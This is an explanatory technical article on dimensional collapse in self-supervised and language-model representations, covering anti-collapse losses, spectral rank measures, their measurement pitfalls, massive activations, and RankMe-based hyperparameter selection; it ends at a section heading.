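# Dimensional collapse in self-supervised and language-model representations: causes, measurement and remedies

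## What dimensional collapse is

Dimensional collapse occurs when the vectors that a trained neural network computes for different inputs vary along far fewer directions than the vectors have coordinates. For example, a network might represent every photograph with 2,048 numbers, while nearly all the differences between photographs lie along fifty directions.

In self-supervised learning, where image and video models learn from unlabelled data, collapse can ruin a training run. In language models, the internal vectors often occupy a narrow region, and researchers still dispute the consequences. In both cases, the worry is about the other systems that build on these vectors, because a classifier cannot recover a distinction that the network has removed.

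### Two views of one input

Self-supervised learning makes a training task out of the data itself. In the version most relevant here, a program makes two randomly distorted copies of an image, called views. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) lists resizing, cropping, colour jitter and blurring as the distortions for SimCLR, a widely used method from 2020. An encoder turns each view into a vector, the representation, for use in later tasks. A small second network, the projector, then usually maps the representation to another vector, the embedding, and the training loss compares embeddings. After training, engineers discard the projector and keep the encoder.

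The loss falls as the embeddings of the two views move together. To bring them together, the network must drop whatever the distortions changed, such as the exact tint of the picture, and it can keep what they left alone, such as the animal in it. Written out, with $f$ for the encoder and projector together and $x_1, x_2$ for the two views, the simplest such loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|^2 .$$

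This loss is exactly zero if $f$ gives the same vector for every image, because the two views then always agree, but the embedding carries no information. This is called complete collapse, and it happens in practice. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a network on this loss alone, and its embeddings shrank to a single point.

### How the main methods avoid a constant output

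Contrastive methods, SimCLR among them, add a force that pushes different images apart. For each image the other images in the batch serve as negatives. In the form that Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, analyse, with $z_i$ and $z_i'$ for the embeddings of the two views of image $i$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(-\|z_i - z_i'\|^2/2)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(-\|z_i - z_j\|^2/2) + \exp(-\|z_i - z_i'\|^2/2)} .$$

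This loss penalizes a constant output. If all embeddings coincide, every exponential equals 1 and each image in a batch of $N$ contributes $\log N$ to the loss. For a batch of 256 that is about 5.5, the same loss as guessing at random which of 256 vectors is the partner.

Decorrelation methods constrain the statistics of the batch instead of using negatives. VICReg's loss has three terms, which pull the two views together, keep the variance of each embedding coordinate from vanishing, and push the covariance between different coordinates towards zero. Barlow Twins gets a similar effect by driving a single matrix, the correlations between the coordinates of one view and those of the other, towards the identity. Pushing the diagonal entries towards one makes the views agree, and pushing the off-diagonal entries towards zero keeps the coordinates from repeating one another.

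In BYOL and SimSiam, one branch of the network, the student, passes its output through an extra network called the predictor and is trained to match the output of the other branch. A stop-gradient makes the optimiser treat that other output as a fixed target, so the gradient of the loss flows back only through the student. In BYOL, the target comes from a teacher whose weights are a slow running average of the student's, while SimSiam uses the same encoder weights in both branches. A constant output would still bring the loss to zero in either method. Training usually doesn't reach that solution, and Balestriero and colleagues report that analyses link this to the asymmetry between the branches and to training dynamics that implicitly maintain the variance. These methods therefore protect against collapse less strongly than a loss that penalises the constant solution directly.

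Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, predict the vector of one part of an input from another part. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model on more than a million hours of video. They drop patches from a clip $y$ to get a masked clip $x$, and minimise

$$\|P(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\|_1$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the predictor, $\Delta_y$ a marker for the positions of the missing patches, $\mathrm{sg}$ the stop-gradient and $\bar\theta$ a running average of the encoder's weights $\theta$. Because the target is a vector and not a set of pixels, the model can leave out what nobody could predict, such as the place of each leaf on a tree. The same freedom, taken to its limit, permits a constant vector, which is perfectly predictable.

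*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) still describes JEPAs as prone to collapse, and models the usual safeguards as different ways of making useful directions grow faster than they decay. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses the term JEPA broadly enough to cover most of the methods above, and likens designing safeguards to Whac-A-Mole. It replaces them with one regulariser, SIGReg, which projects the embeddings onto many random lines and penalises any projection that departs from a bell curve. The target is an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) finds that encoders trained this way do not reach that target, and argues that the target conflicts with the part of the loss that aligns the views.

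### The covariance spectrum

To say how round or flat a cloud of vectors is, one needs its covariance matrix. For $N$ vectors $z_i$ with mean $\bar z$ it is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)(z_i - \bar z)^T .$$

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix $C$ are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction $v$ for which $Cv = \lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the cloud along that direction. The covariance spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order.

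In three dimensions, a ball-shaped cloud of points has three equal covariance eigenvalues, say (1, 1, 1). A flat disc has (1, 1, 0), a thin needle (1, 0, 0), and a single point (0, 0, 0). The disc and the needle are examples of dimensional collapse, while the point is complete collapse. A tilted disc still has variance along all three coordinate axes, so checking the coordinates one at a time would not reveal that it is flat, but the eigenvalues would, because they do not depend on the tilt.

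Hua and colleagues compared three versions of training in one experiment. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with 128-dimensional embeddings. With the matching loss alone, all the embeddings collapsed to a single point. When they rescaled each coordinate to unit variance, the embeddings no longer shrank to a point but varied along only a few directions. When they whitened the embeddings, which also makes the coordinates uncorrelated, the embeddings spread evenly in all directions. They then measured each version's accuracy with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen representations.

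| Treatment of the embeddings | Average standard deviation | Average absolute correlation between coordinates | Training loss | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.44% |
| Unit variance per coordinate | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.85% |
| Whitening | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.41% |

With unit variance alone, each of the 128 coordinates varies across inputs, but they all carry nearly the same number. If every pair correlated at 0.99, the largest eigenvalue would hold 99% of the total variance. The loss is lowest where the representation is worst, so a falling loss does not reveal the collapse. When the same researchers cut the embeddings to two coordinates, whitening gained only about 3 points over unit variance, compared with nearly 14 for 128 coordinates. The experiment is small, and whitening changes the gradients as well as the spectrum, so the results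 do not establish how much of the gain comes from the extra directions.

Contrastive negatives do not remove the problem either. They stop all the embeddings from collapsing to a single point, but embeddings can stay apart from one another while varying in only some of the available dimensions. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 passes and computed the spectrum of its 128-dimensional embeddings on held-out images. About 30 of the values had dropped to zero, according to Meta AI. Jing and colleagues attribute the lost dimensions to overly strong distortions of the images and to the way gradient descent trains stacked layers. These measurements were made on the projector's output, which is normally discarded after training. The representations fed into the projector often keep their spread, but in the same study they collapsed when the model was trained without a projector.

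In practice, collapse is usually a matter of degree. A constant output has a covariance matrix of rank zero, but according to *SADL* (2026), training more often ends in a concentrated spectrum, a nearly vanishing scale or poorer predictions. In an exploratory audit of training runs, the paper flagged 13 because their effective rank, a count of directions weighted by their variance, was less than half that of a healthy run at the same stage.

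### Token embeddings and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a learned vector, called a token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. ("Embedding" has a different meaning in self-supervised vision.) A transformer, the standard architecture, passes the embeddings of the text's tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state.

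At the top of the stack the model turns the last hidden state $h$ into a prediction. As Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, set out, the probability of vocabulary item $y$ is

$$P(y \mid h) = \frac{\exp\langle h, w_y\rangle}{\sum_l \exp\langle h, w_l\rangle}$$

where $w_y$ is the output token embedding of $y$. Many models use one table for input and output, a practice called weight tying. There are thus at least two clouds to examine, one with a point for each vocabulary item and one with a point for each token in running text, and the second changes from layer to layer. A finding about one cloud does not carry over to the other.

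Complete collapse is much less of a risk in a language model than in a vision model trained only to match views of the same image. If the final hidden state were the same for every context, the language model could do no better than predict overall word frequencies, and its loss would stay high. Balestriero and LeCun make the same point about labels in supervised learning.

### A shared offset and tokens that grow alike

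Papers on language models often measure the spread of vectors by cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, averaged it over pairs of randomly chosen words from different sentences. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. These averages do not support the conclusion that the hidden states use only a few directions.

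Suppose that every vector is the sum of a common vector $m$ of squared length 9 and an individual part $e_i$ of squared length 1, and that the individual parts point in independent random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The inner product of two such vectors is

$$9 + \langle m, e_i\rangle + \langle m, e_j\rangle + \langle e_i, e_j\rangle$$

and the last three terms are small and average zero. The squared length of each vector is about 9 + 1 = 10. The average cosine is therefore close to 9/10, or 0.9. Subtract the mean from every vector and only the individual parts remain, with an average cosine of about 0. The covariance matrix is the same before and after, since its formula subtracts the mean anyway: 1,000 equal eigenvalues of 0.001. The cloud was a ball all along, a long way from the origin.

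Average cosine can also miss a real collapse. If half the vectors equal $u$ and half equal $-u$, their pairwise cosines are all 1 or −1 and average about zero, but the covariance has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Because average cosine and the spectrum measure different properties, *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) tracks both during training, computing the cosine over 2,048 held-out representations and the effective rank from the covariance.

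Token rank collapse is a separate phenomenon, in which the vectors for the tokens in one sequence converge. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence, and repeated averaging makes them more similar. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, prove that in a network of attention layers alone, all the tokens converge to the same vector at a rate doubly exponential in depth. Ordinary transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and largely prevent this convergence. Even when it occurs, different sequences can converge to different, well-spread vectors, so token rank collapse can happen without dimensional collapse across inputs.

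A shared offset also makes the token vectors within a sequence look parallel, so it is useful to compare them with token vectors from other texts. Ethayarajh did this for GPT-2 and found that words from the same sentence were no more alike than words picked at random. GPT-2's vectors are therefore nearly parallel because of something that affects all text alike, not because tokens merge within each sentence.

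### Where the names come from

The language-model terms are older than the self-supervised ones. In 2019, Gao and colleagues coined "representation degeneration problem" after finding that the token embeddings of an English-to-German translation transformer lay in a narrow cone, with a positive cosine between almost every pair. They attributed this to training that pushes rare words away from most hidden states and therefore in similar directions. The same year, Ethayarajh described the hidden states of three models as anisotropic, meaning unevenly spread across directions. Both papers relied heavily on cosines, so their findings are more direct evidence of a shared offset than of the number of directions in use. Researchers at first considered anisotropy a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work that questions this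 view, partly because some of the measures are brittle and partly because a perfectly even spread does not always suit clustered data.

The term "dimensional collapse" comes from research on self-supervised vision. Hua and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for methods without negatives, and Jing and colleagues showed later that year that the collapse also occurs in contrastive methods.

Neural collapse and model collapse are different phenomena from dimensional collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes them. Neural collapse happens late in classifier training, when the features of each class gather at their mean and the class means move as far apart as they can. With ten classes, the means span only nine dimensions, so the spectrum is steep, but this arrangement often helps the classifier. Model collapse is the decline of generative models that train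 on the output of earlier models.

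## Measuring how many directions a representation uses

A representation with 2,048 coordinates has 2,048 covariance eigenvalues, and most papers reduce them to one number. Papers use at least six different measures to do this, two of which sometimes go by the same name. Each measure's value also depends on choices made before applying the formula, such as which layer to measure and whether to subtract the mean.

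### From a trained model to a spectrum

The inputs used for the measurement should resemble the data the model will be used on, because the spectrum depends on the data as well as the model. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured eight open language models on three collections of English text. The participation ratio, one of the measures defined below, differed by up to a factor of three between collections, although the models' ranking changed much less. The number of inputs should be several times the number of coordinates. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) uses 25,600 samples for embeddings with 2,048 coordinates.

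The next choice is which layer and vector to measure. For a self-supervised image model, one can measure either the representation or the embedding, and their spectra can be very different. Garrido and colleagues measure the embedding. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) applies the same formula to the representation, because public repositories usually provide only the encoder. For a language model, one can take a single vector per text, either the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens (mean pooling). One can also combine the hidden states of all tokens from all texts into one set.

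The chosen vectors form the rows of a matrix $Z$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. To obtain the covariance spectrum, subtract from each column its mean, and compute the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the result. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are then

$$\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2 / N .$$

If $Z$ is too large for memory, a program can build up the $d \times d$ covariance matrix batch by batch and compute its eigenvalues. This loses some precision because the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values. In 32-bit arithmetic, with a relative rounding error of about $10^{-7}$, any singular value below roughly 1/3,000 of the largest is lost to rounding error.

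It helps to plot the values in descending order on a logarithmic vertical axis before summarising them, because on an ordinary axis everything after the first few looks like zero. On a logarithmic axis, missing directions appear as a sharp drop, as in the SimCLR embeddings of Jing and colleagues. A steady slope means that the variance is uneven but every direction still carries some. Arputharaj and colleagues plotted the spectra of image encoders with 1,000 to 1,024 coordinates and found that they stay fairly flat over most of their length and then drop sharply.

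### Summarising the spectrum in one number

If a set of four-dimensional vectors has covariance eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the total variance is 10, and the four principal directions hold 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% of it.

The effective rank treats these shares as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j} .$$

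If $k$ directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is $k$. In the example, the entropy is 0.708, so the effective rank is $e^{0.708}$, or about 2.0.

RankMe is the same formula with singular values in place of eigenvalues:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} .$$

Garrido and colleagues credit the formula to Roy and Vetterli (2007) and add a tiny constant to each share for numerical stability. Their definition does not centre the data. If the data in the example are centred, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, 2.83, 1, 0.71 and 0.71, and the shares become 54%, 19%, 13% and 13%. RankMe is then about 3.3. It exceeds the effective rank because taking square roots reduces the ratio of the largest value to the smallest from sixteen to four.

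The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, which gives the large ones more weight:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{100}{65.5} \approx 1.5 .$$

The stable rank goes further and depends only on the share of the largest eigenvalue:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1} = \frac{10}{8} = 1.25 .$$

Some papers call this quantity NE Sum. As Arputharaj and colleagues point out, the two are equal once the data are centred.

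On centred data, RankMe ≥ effective rank ≥ participation ratio ≥ stable rank. All four are equal when the variance is spread evenly. The table shows how they respond to changes in the example.

| Eigenvalues | RankMe | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| 8, 1, 1, 0 | 2.63 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
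| 800, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The cloud loses one direction between the second and third rows. RankMe falls by a fifth, the participation ratio hardly changes, and the stable rank stays the same. RankMe is therefore the best of the four at detecting the loss of weak directions, while the participation ratio and the stable rank mainly measure how much the strongest directions dominate.

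The decay exponent describes the slope of the spectrum and not a number of directions. It assumes that the eigenvalues follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

and estimates $\alpha$ by fitting a straight line to $\log \lambda_i$ against $\log i$. A flat spectrum has an exponent of 0, and a larger exponent means more concentration, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to the measures above. For the example, a least-squares line through all four points gives about 2.1.

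IsoScore compares the variance shares with a perfectly even distribution. In the definition of Kalinowski (2026), in *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, it is a normalised distance between the shares $p_i$ and the equal shares $1/d$, rescaled so that 1 means equal eigenvalues and values near 0 mean that a few directions hold the variance. Kalinowski does not specify the distance. If it is the ordinary Euclidean one, its square is

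$$\sum_i \Big(p_i - \frac{1}{d}\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{\text{participation ratio}} - \frac{1}{d},$$

which is 0.405 in the example. With that distance, IsoScore puts spectra of the same dimension in the same order as the participation ratio does.

Many papers also count the principal directions needed to reach a fixed share of the variance. In the example, two directions reach 90% and three reach 95%.

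Arputharaj and colleagues tested RankMe and the stable rank on artificial power-law spectra, with exponents from −2 to 2 and between 100 and 5,000 coordinates. After sorting, a negative exponent gives a spectrum that starts flat and then drops, like those they saw in real encoders. Both measures peak when the spectrum is flat throughout. Near that peak, the stable rank changes quickly with the exponent and RankMe changes slowly, so RankMe is poor at distinguishing between two nearly flat spectra.

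Dividing a measure by the number of coordinates makes models of different widths comparable only for some spectra. In the same tests, it worked for spectra that are flat or that are flat and then drop, but not for those that decay from the start. For example, if a spectrum follows a power law with exponent 1, its stable rank is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/d$, or about 5.2 for 100 coordinates and 7.5 for 1,000. The divided value therefore falls from 0.052 to 0.0075, even though both spectra follow the same power law.

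Papers use the name "effective rank" for different formulas. *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) reports an effective rank of 384 and a stable rank of 6.98 for the same set of sentence vectors from a small text encoder. Its effective rank uses the RankMe formula, which is computed from singular values. Chakraborty and colleagues use the eigenvalue formula and divide by the number of eigenvalues, so their effective ranks all lie between 0 and 1. Values computed with different formulas cannot be compared across papers, because an effective rank of 2.0 in one and a RankMe of 3.3 in another may describe the same set of vectors. Even with a single formula, Garrido and colleagues advise comparing only runs of the same training method, because performance also depends on things other than the rank of the embeddings.

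### Too few samples

A matrix with $N$ rows has at most $N$ nonzero singular values, and centring lowers that maximum to $N-1$. The centred representations of 100 images therefore span at most 99 directions, even if the encoder uses all of its 2,048 coordinates equally.

The error does not stop once $N$ exceeds $d$. In any finite sample some directions have more variance than they should by chance and others have less, which makes the measured spectrum steeper than the true one. For independent samples from a Gaussian cloud, the participation ratio approximately obeys

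$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{N} .$$

A round cloud in 1,000 dimensions therefore has a measured participation ratio of about 91 with 100 samples, 500 with 1,000 samples and 909 with 10,000. For a round cloud with the 2,048 coordinates and 25,600 samples that Garrido and colleagues use, the measured value would be about 93% of the true one. A strongly concentrated spectrum needs far fewer samples. In the four-eigenvalue example, 100 samples already give about 1.50, compared with the true value of 1.53. The bias is therefore largest for well-spread representations, and a small sample can make a model that hasn't collapsed look much like one that has.

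For language models, sample size is harder to judge because neighbouring tokens in a text resemble one another and so provide fewer independent samples than their number suggests. Chakraborty and colleagues computed their measures with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts, at a context length of 100 tokens. With 10 prompts, the order of the eight models by participation ratio was almost unrelated to their order with 1,000 prompts (the rank correlation was 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order). For effective rank, the correlation was 0.57. With 100 or more prompts, it was at least 0.98 for both measures, but individual values still changed. The participation ratio of Qwen2.5-14B, divided by the number of eigenvalues, fell from 0.007 to 0.004 as the sample grew beyond 100 prompts. A simple check is to double the sample until the value stops changing, then use that sample size for every model compared.

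### The fitting range of the decay exponent

The exponent depends on which eigenvalues are used to fit the line. In the example, fitting all four gives 2.1, leaving out the largest gives about 1.05, and using only the two largest gives 3.

Real spectra cause the same trouble, since few are straight lines on logarithmic axes. If a spectrum is flat and then drops, a fit to the flat part gives an exponent near 0 and a fit to the drop gives a large one, and neither describes the whole spectrum. Arputharaj and colleagues used one fixed range for every model, from the tenth eigenvalue to the one whose index is 90% of the dimension. This treats all models alike and leaves out the few dominant directions and the noisy end of the tail. They still judged the exponent unstable and dropped it from their later analysis. A published exponent is hard to interpret without its fitting range, and ideally the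 paper also plots the fitted line over the spectrum.

### Coordinate scaling and the uncentred mean

All these measures depend on how each coordinate is scaled. Suppose the four directions in the example are the coordinate axes, and some layer multiplies the first coordinate by ten. Its variance rises from 8 to 800, and the effective rank falls from 2.03 to 1.02, as shown in the last row of the table. The scaling removes no information, since a linear classifier could undo it by dividing one weight by ten.

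One remedy is to standardise, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example this makes all four eigenvalues equal, and every count of directions becomes 4. Standardising does not hide real redundancy between coordinates, so the unit-variance embeddings of Hua and colleagues, whose coordinates are almost identical, would still look collapsed. But it also scales up coordinates that contain only faint noise until they count as much as any other. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) computes both RankMe on the original matrix and the effective rank after centring and standardising, for each layer of seven video and multimodal models. A large gap between the two would suggest that differences of scale, or a large mean, account for much of the concentration.

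The mean matters whenever a program applies RankMe to the raw matrix. With $m$ for the mean vector and $C$ for the covariance matrix,

$$\frac{1}{N} Z^T Z = C + m m^T ,$$

so the mean acts like one extra direction of variance, with a size equal to its squared length. If the example has a mean of length 10 along its leading direction, the largest value becomes 108 in place of 8, and RankMe falls from 3.3 to 2.0. The mean can also push the number up. A mean of length 1 along a fifth coordinate that never varies raises RankMe to 4.2, although nothing about the differences between inputs has changed. Language models often have a large shared offset, as Ethayarajh's cosines for GPT-2 suggest, so for them the choice can decide the result. It is cleaner to centre the data and report the length of the mean separately.

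### Pooled and per-token data

Hidden states vary from text to text and also from token to token within a text. For texts of equal length, the covariance of all token vectors splits exactly into two parts:

$$C_{\text{tokens}} = C_{\text{between texts}} + C_{\text{within texts}} .$$

Mean pooling keeps only the variance between texts, which can lower or raise the effective rank. Suppose that in the example the direction with variance 8 varies only within texts and has the same average in every text, while the other three directions vary only between texts. The pooled vectors then have eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.5. They span one direction fewer than the tokens, but their effective rank is higher, at 2.8 compared with 2.0.

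Boukhari compared four ways of combining token vectors in two small text encoders. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens, consistently gave the highest effective ranks (by the RankMe formula), while mean pooling gave the most compressed spectra. The encoders were the same, so these differences came from the pooling alone. Padding and special tokens also affect the measurement, because they add near-identical vectors to the data. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues remove both before averaging.

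### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

In a transformer, a few coordinates can be so large that they alone determine how many directions a representation appears to use. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are far larger than the rest. A massive activation is a huge value in one coordinate at one token, usually the first token of the text or a delimiter, and it stays nearly the same regardless of the input. The usual threshold is an absolute value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the layer's median (Sun and colleagues, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024, cited in McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

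Massive activations occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that collect attention when no token is relevant. Each token's attention weights must sum to one across the tokens it can attend to, even if none of them is relevant. The sink tends to be the first token, which every later token can attend to.

During training, gradients from all the later tokens that attend to the sink add up there. In most current models, each block first rescales its input to a standard size, so the block's output depends mostly on the direction of the hidden state and hardly on its length. The gradient that flows back through the rescaling, however, shrinks in proportion to that length. McClendon and colleagues take the following bound from work by Chen and colleagues (2026):

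$$\|g_x\| \le \frac{\|\gamma\|_\infty \, \|g_y\|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the sink token's hidden state, $g_x$ is the gradient that reaches it, $g_y$ is the gradient arriving at the output of the rescaling step, $\gamma$ is that step's learned gains, and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root-mean-square size of the coordinates of $x$. A vector with a very large norm damps the accumulated gradient with almost no effect on the forward computation. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the product of gradient and size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, so the damping depends on the norm of the whole vector rather than on any particular coordinate.

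Which coordinates grow largest depends on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters, differed only in their seed, and their three largest sink coordinates had no overlap. In one of the runs, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The other large coordinates then slowly shrank, and between steps 16,000 and 143,000 the top three's share of the sink token's squared length grew from 0.55 to 0.99.

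The optimiser helps to sustain the large coordinates. AdamW, the standard choice, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a tiny but persistent gradient still produces a substantial step. For the weights that feed the large coordinates, McClendon and colleagues measured a raw growth rate of about $10^{-4}$, far below the rate of 0.01 at which weight decay shrinks all weights. After AdamW's division, the growth rate exceeded the decay rate. Weight decay also limits the size of the activations. When its strength $\lambda$ was varied, the peak of the massive activation scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, and without weight decay the activation did not peak during the run. These interventions used small models, mainly one with 51 million parameters. The paper also cites Park and colleagues (2025), who replaced Adam with another optimiser and trained a model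 of 1.4 billion parameters without the usual outliers.

A short calculation shows what one such value does to a spectrum. Suppose that texts have 100 tokens, that the hidden state has 1,500 coordinates with a variance of 1 each, and that the first token has the value 8,000 in one further coordinate where all other tokens are near zero. The variance of that coordinate is

$$8000^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 634{,}000 ,$$

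against 1,500 for everything else together. One direction then holds 99.8% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.005. With a value of 35 in place of 8,000, the same coordinate would hold less than 1%.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. They also counted the principal directions needed to reach fixed shares of the variance. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions covered 90% or even 95% of the variance, and the number rose again only in the final layers. In Llama, the number fell gradually. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B still held grammatical information, since a small classifier trained on those from halfway through the model identified the grammatical form of English words with about 96% accuracy.

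Chakraborty and colleagues found a even more extreme result than this. In all eight of their models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the variance in the middle layers lay in essentially one direction. The two papers may disagree about Llama because they used different tokens. Li and Subramani took the hidden state of one target word at a time, while Chakraborty and colleagues analysed the tokens of each prompt together. Llama's tokeniser normally places a special marker before the text, and a massive activation on that marker would appear only in Chakraborty and colleagues' data. Neither paper tests this explanation.

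Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether outlier dimensions drive their measures. They took 2,048 token vectors per model, found the five coordinates with the highest variance, and clipped their values at three standard deviations from the mean. Before clipping, the highest-variance coordinate accounted for about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together for about 19%. Clipping left the rank measures essentially unchanged. The models kept the same order on both effective rank and participation ratio, and the participation ratios before and after clipping were indistinguishable on the plot.

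This result is reassuring for the last layer, the paper's default, but it does not apply to the middle layers, where a single direction holds almost all the variance. Clipping at three standard deviations trims rare spikes but hardly changes a coordinate whose values are large for every token. It can also fail on spikes, because a spike inflates the standard deviation that sets the limit. In the calculation above, the limit would be about 2,400, and after clipping the coordinate would still hold more than 97% of the variance. A more direct check is to compute the spectrum with and without the first token of every text. If removing that token sharply raises the effective rank, the low value came from the attention sink and not from the hidden states of the other tokens.

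## Judging whether a low effective rank is a fault

Whether a low effective rank does harm depends on what later tasks need, and the spectrum does not contain that information. Researchers have therefore compared spectral measures of many trained models with the models' accuracy on labelled tasks. Among self-supervised image models trained with the same method, a higher effective rank usually goes with better accuracy. The relationship is much weaker across methods and architectures, and in some sentence encoders a higher effective rank goes with worse accuracy.

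### Rank as a limit on linear probes

Garrido and colleagues base RankMe on a limit that applies to any linear probe. Let the rows of $Z$ be the embeddings of the training images, and let $Y$ hold the labels, with one column per class and a 1 in the column of the correct class. The probe's outputs are $P = ZW + \mathbf{1}b^T$, where $W$ and $b$ are its learned weights and offsets. Multiplying by $W$ cannot raise the rank of $Z$, and adding the offsets raises it by at most one. A matrix $P$ of rank $k$ can come no closer to $Y$ than

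$$\|Y - P\|_F^2 \ \ge\ \sum_{r>k} \sigma_r(Y)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_r(Y)$ are the singular values of $Y$ in descending order. A collapsed embedding therefore puts a floor under the probe's squared error, and the floor disappears once the rank reaches the number of classes.

This explains how collapse can hurt, but not how much it hurts in practice. A classifier only needs to give the correct class the highest score, which is easier than reaching a low squared error. A linear classifier can separate any number of classes in two dimensions if they lie at different angles around a circle. The bound also concerns exact rank, which counts a direction with tiny variance the same as any other.

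### Choosing hyperparameters by RankMe

Garrido and colleagues tested the idea on 110 ResNet-50 models, each trained for 100 passes over ImageNet. They trained the models with SimCLR, VICReg, two close variants of these, and DINO, a method based on clustering. Within each method they varied the loss weights or temperatures, the learning rate and the weight decay, and measured linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and ten other datasets. For a given method, accuracy generally rose with the RankMe of the embeddings, most clearly for DINO. The pattern was similar with three-layer and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

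Garrido and colleagues conclude that a high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. Some models with full-rank embeddings performed badly, and the best VICReg model on a dataset of car photographs did not have the highest rank.

They also used RankMe to choose hyperparameters. Varying one hyperparameter at a time, they took the value with the highest RankMe and compared its ImageNet accuracy with that of the value chosen using labels. The table gives seven of the nine searches, with accuracy measured on the embeddings. Its last column gives the accuracy for the value whose decay exponent is closest to 1.

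| Method and hyperparameter | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by decay exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 59.7% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| VICReg, learning rate | 59.7% | 59.7% | 36.2% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 56.9% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 56.9% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| SimCLR, weight decay | 57.1% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 54.6% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
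| DINO, student temperature | 64.8% | 64.8% | 53.3% |

Across all nine searches, choosing settings without labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points on average and 1.3 at most. On the other ten datasets, the differences were larger in both directions. RankMe's choice of SimCLR temperature beat the choice made with ImageNet labels by 1.7 points, but its choice of DINO teacher temperature did worse by 3.0. The design somewhat favours RankMe because Garrido and colleagues deliberately varied settings that directly affect the rank.

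### The claim that a decay exponent of 1 is best

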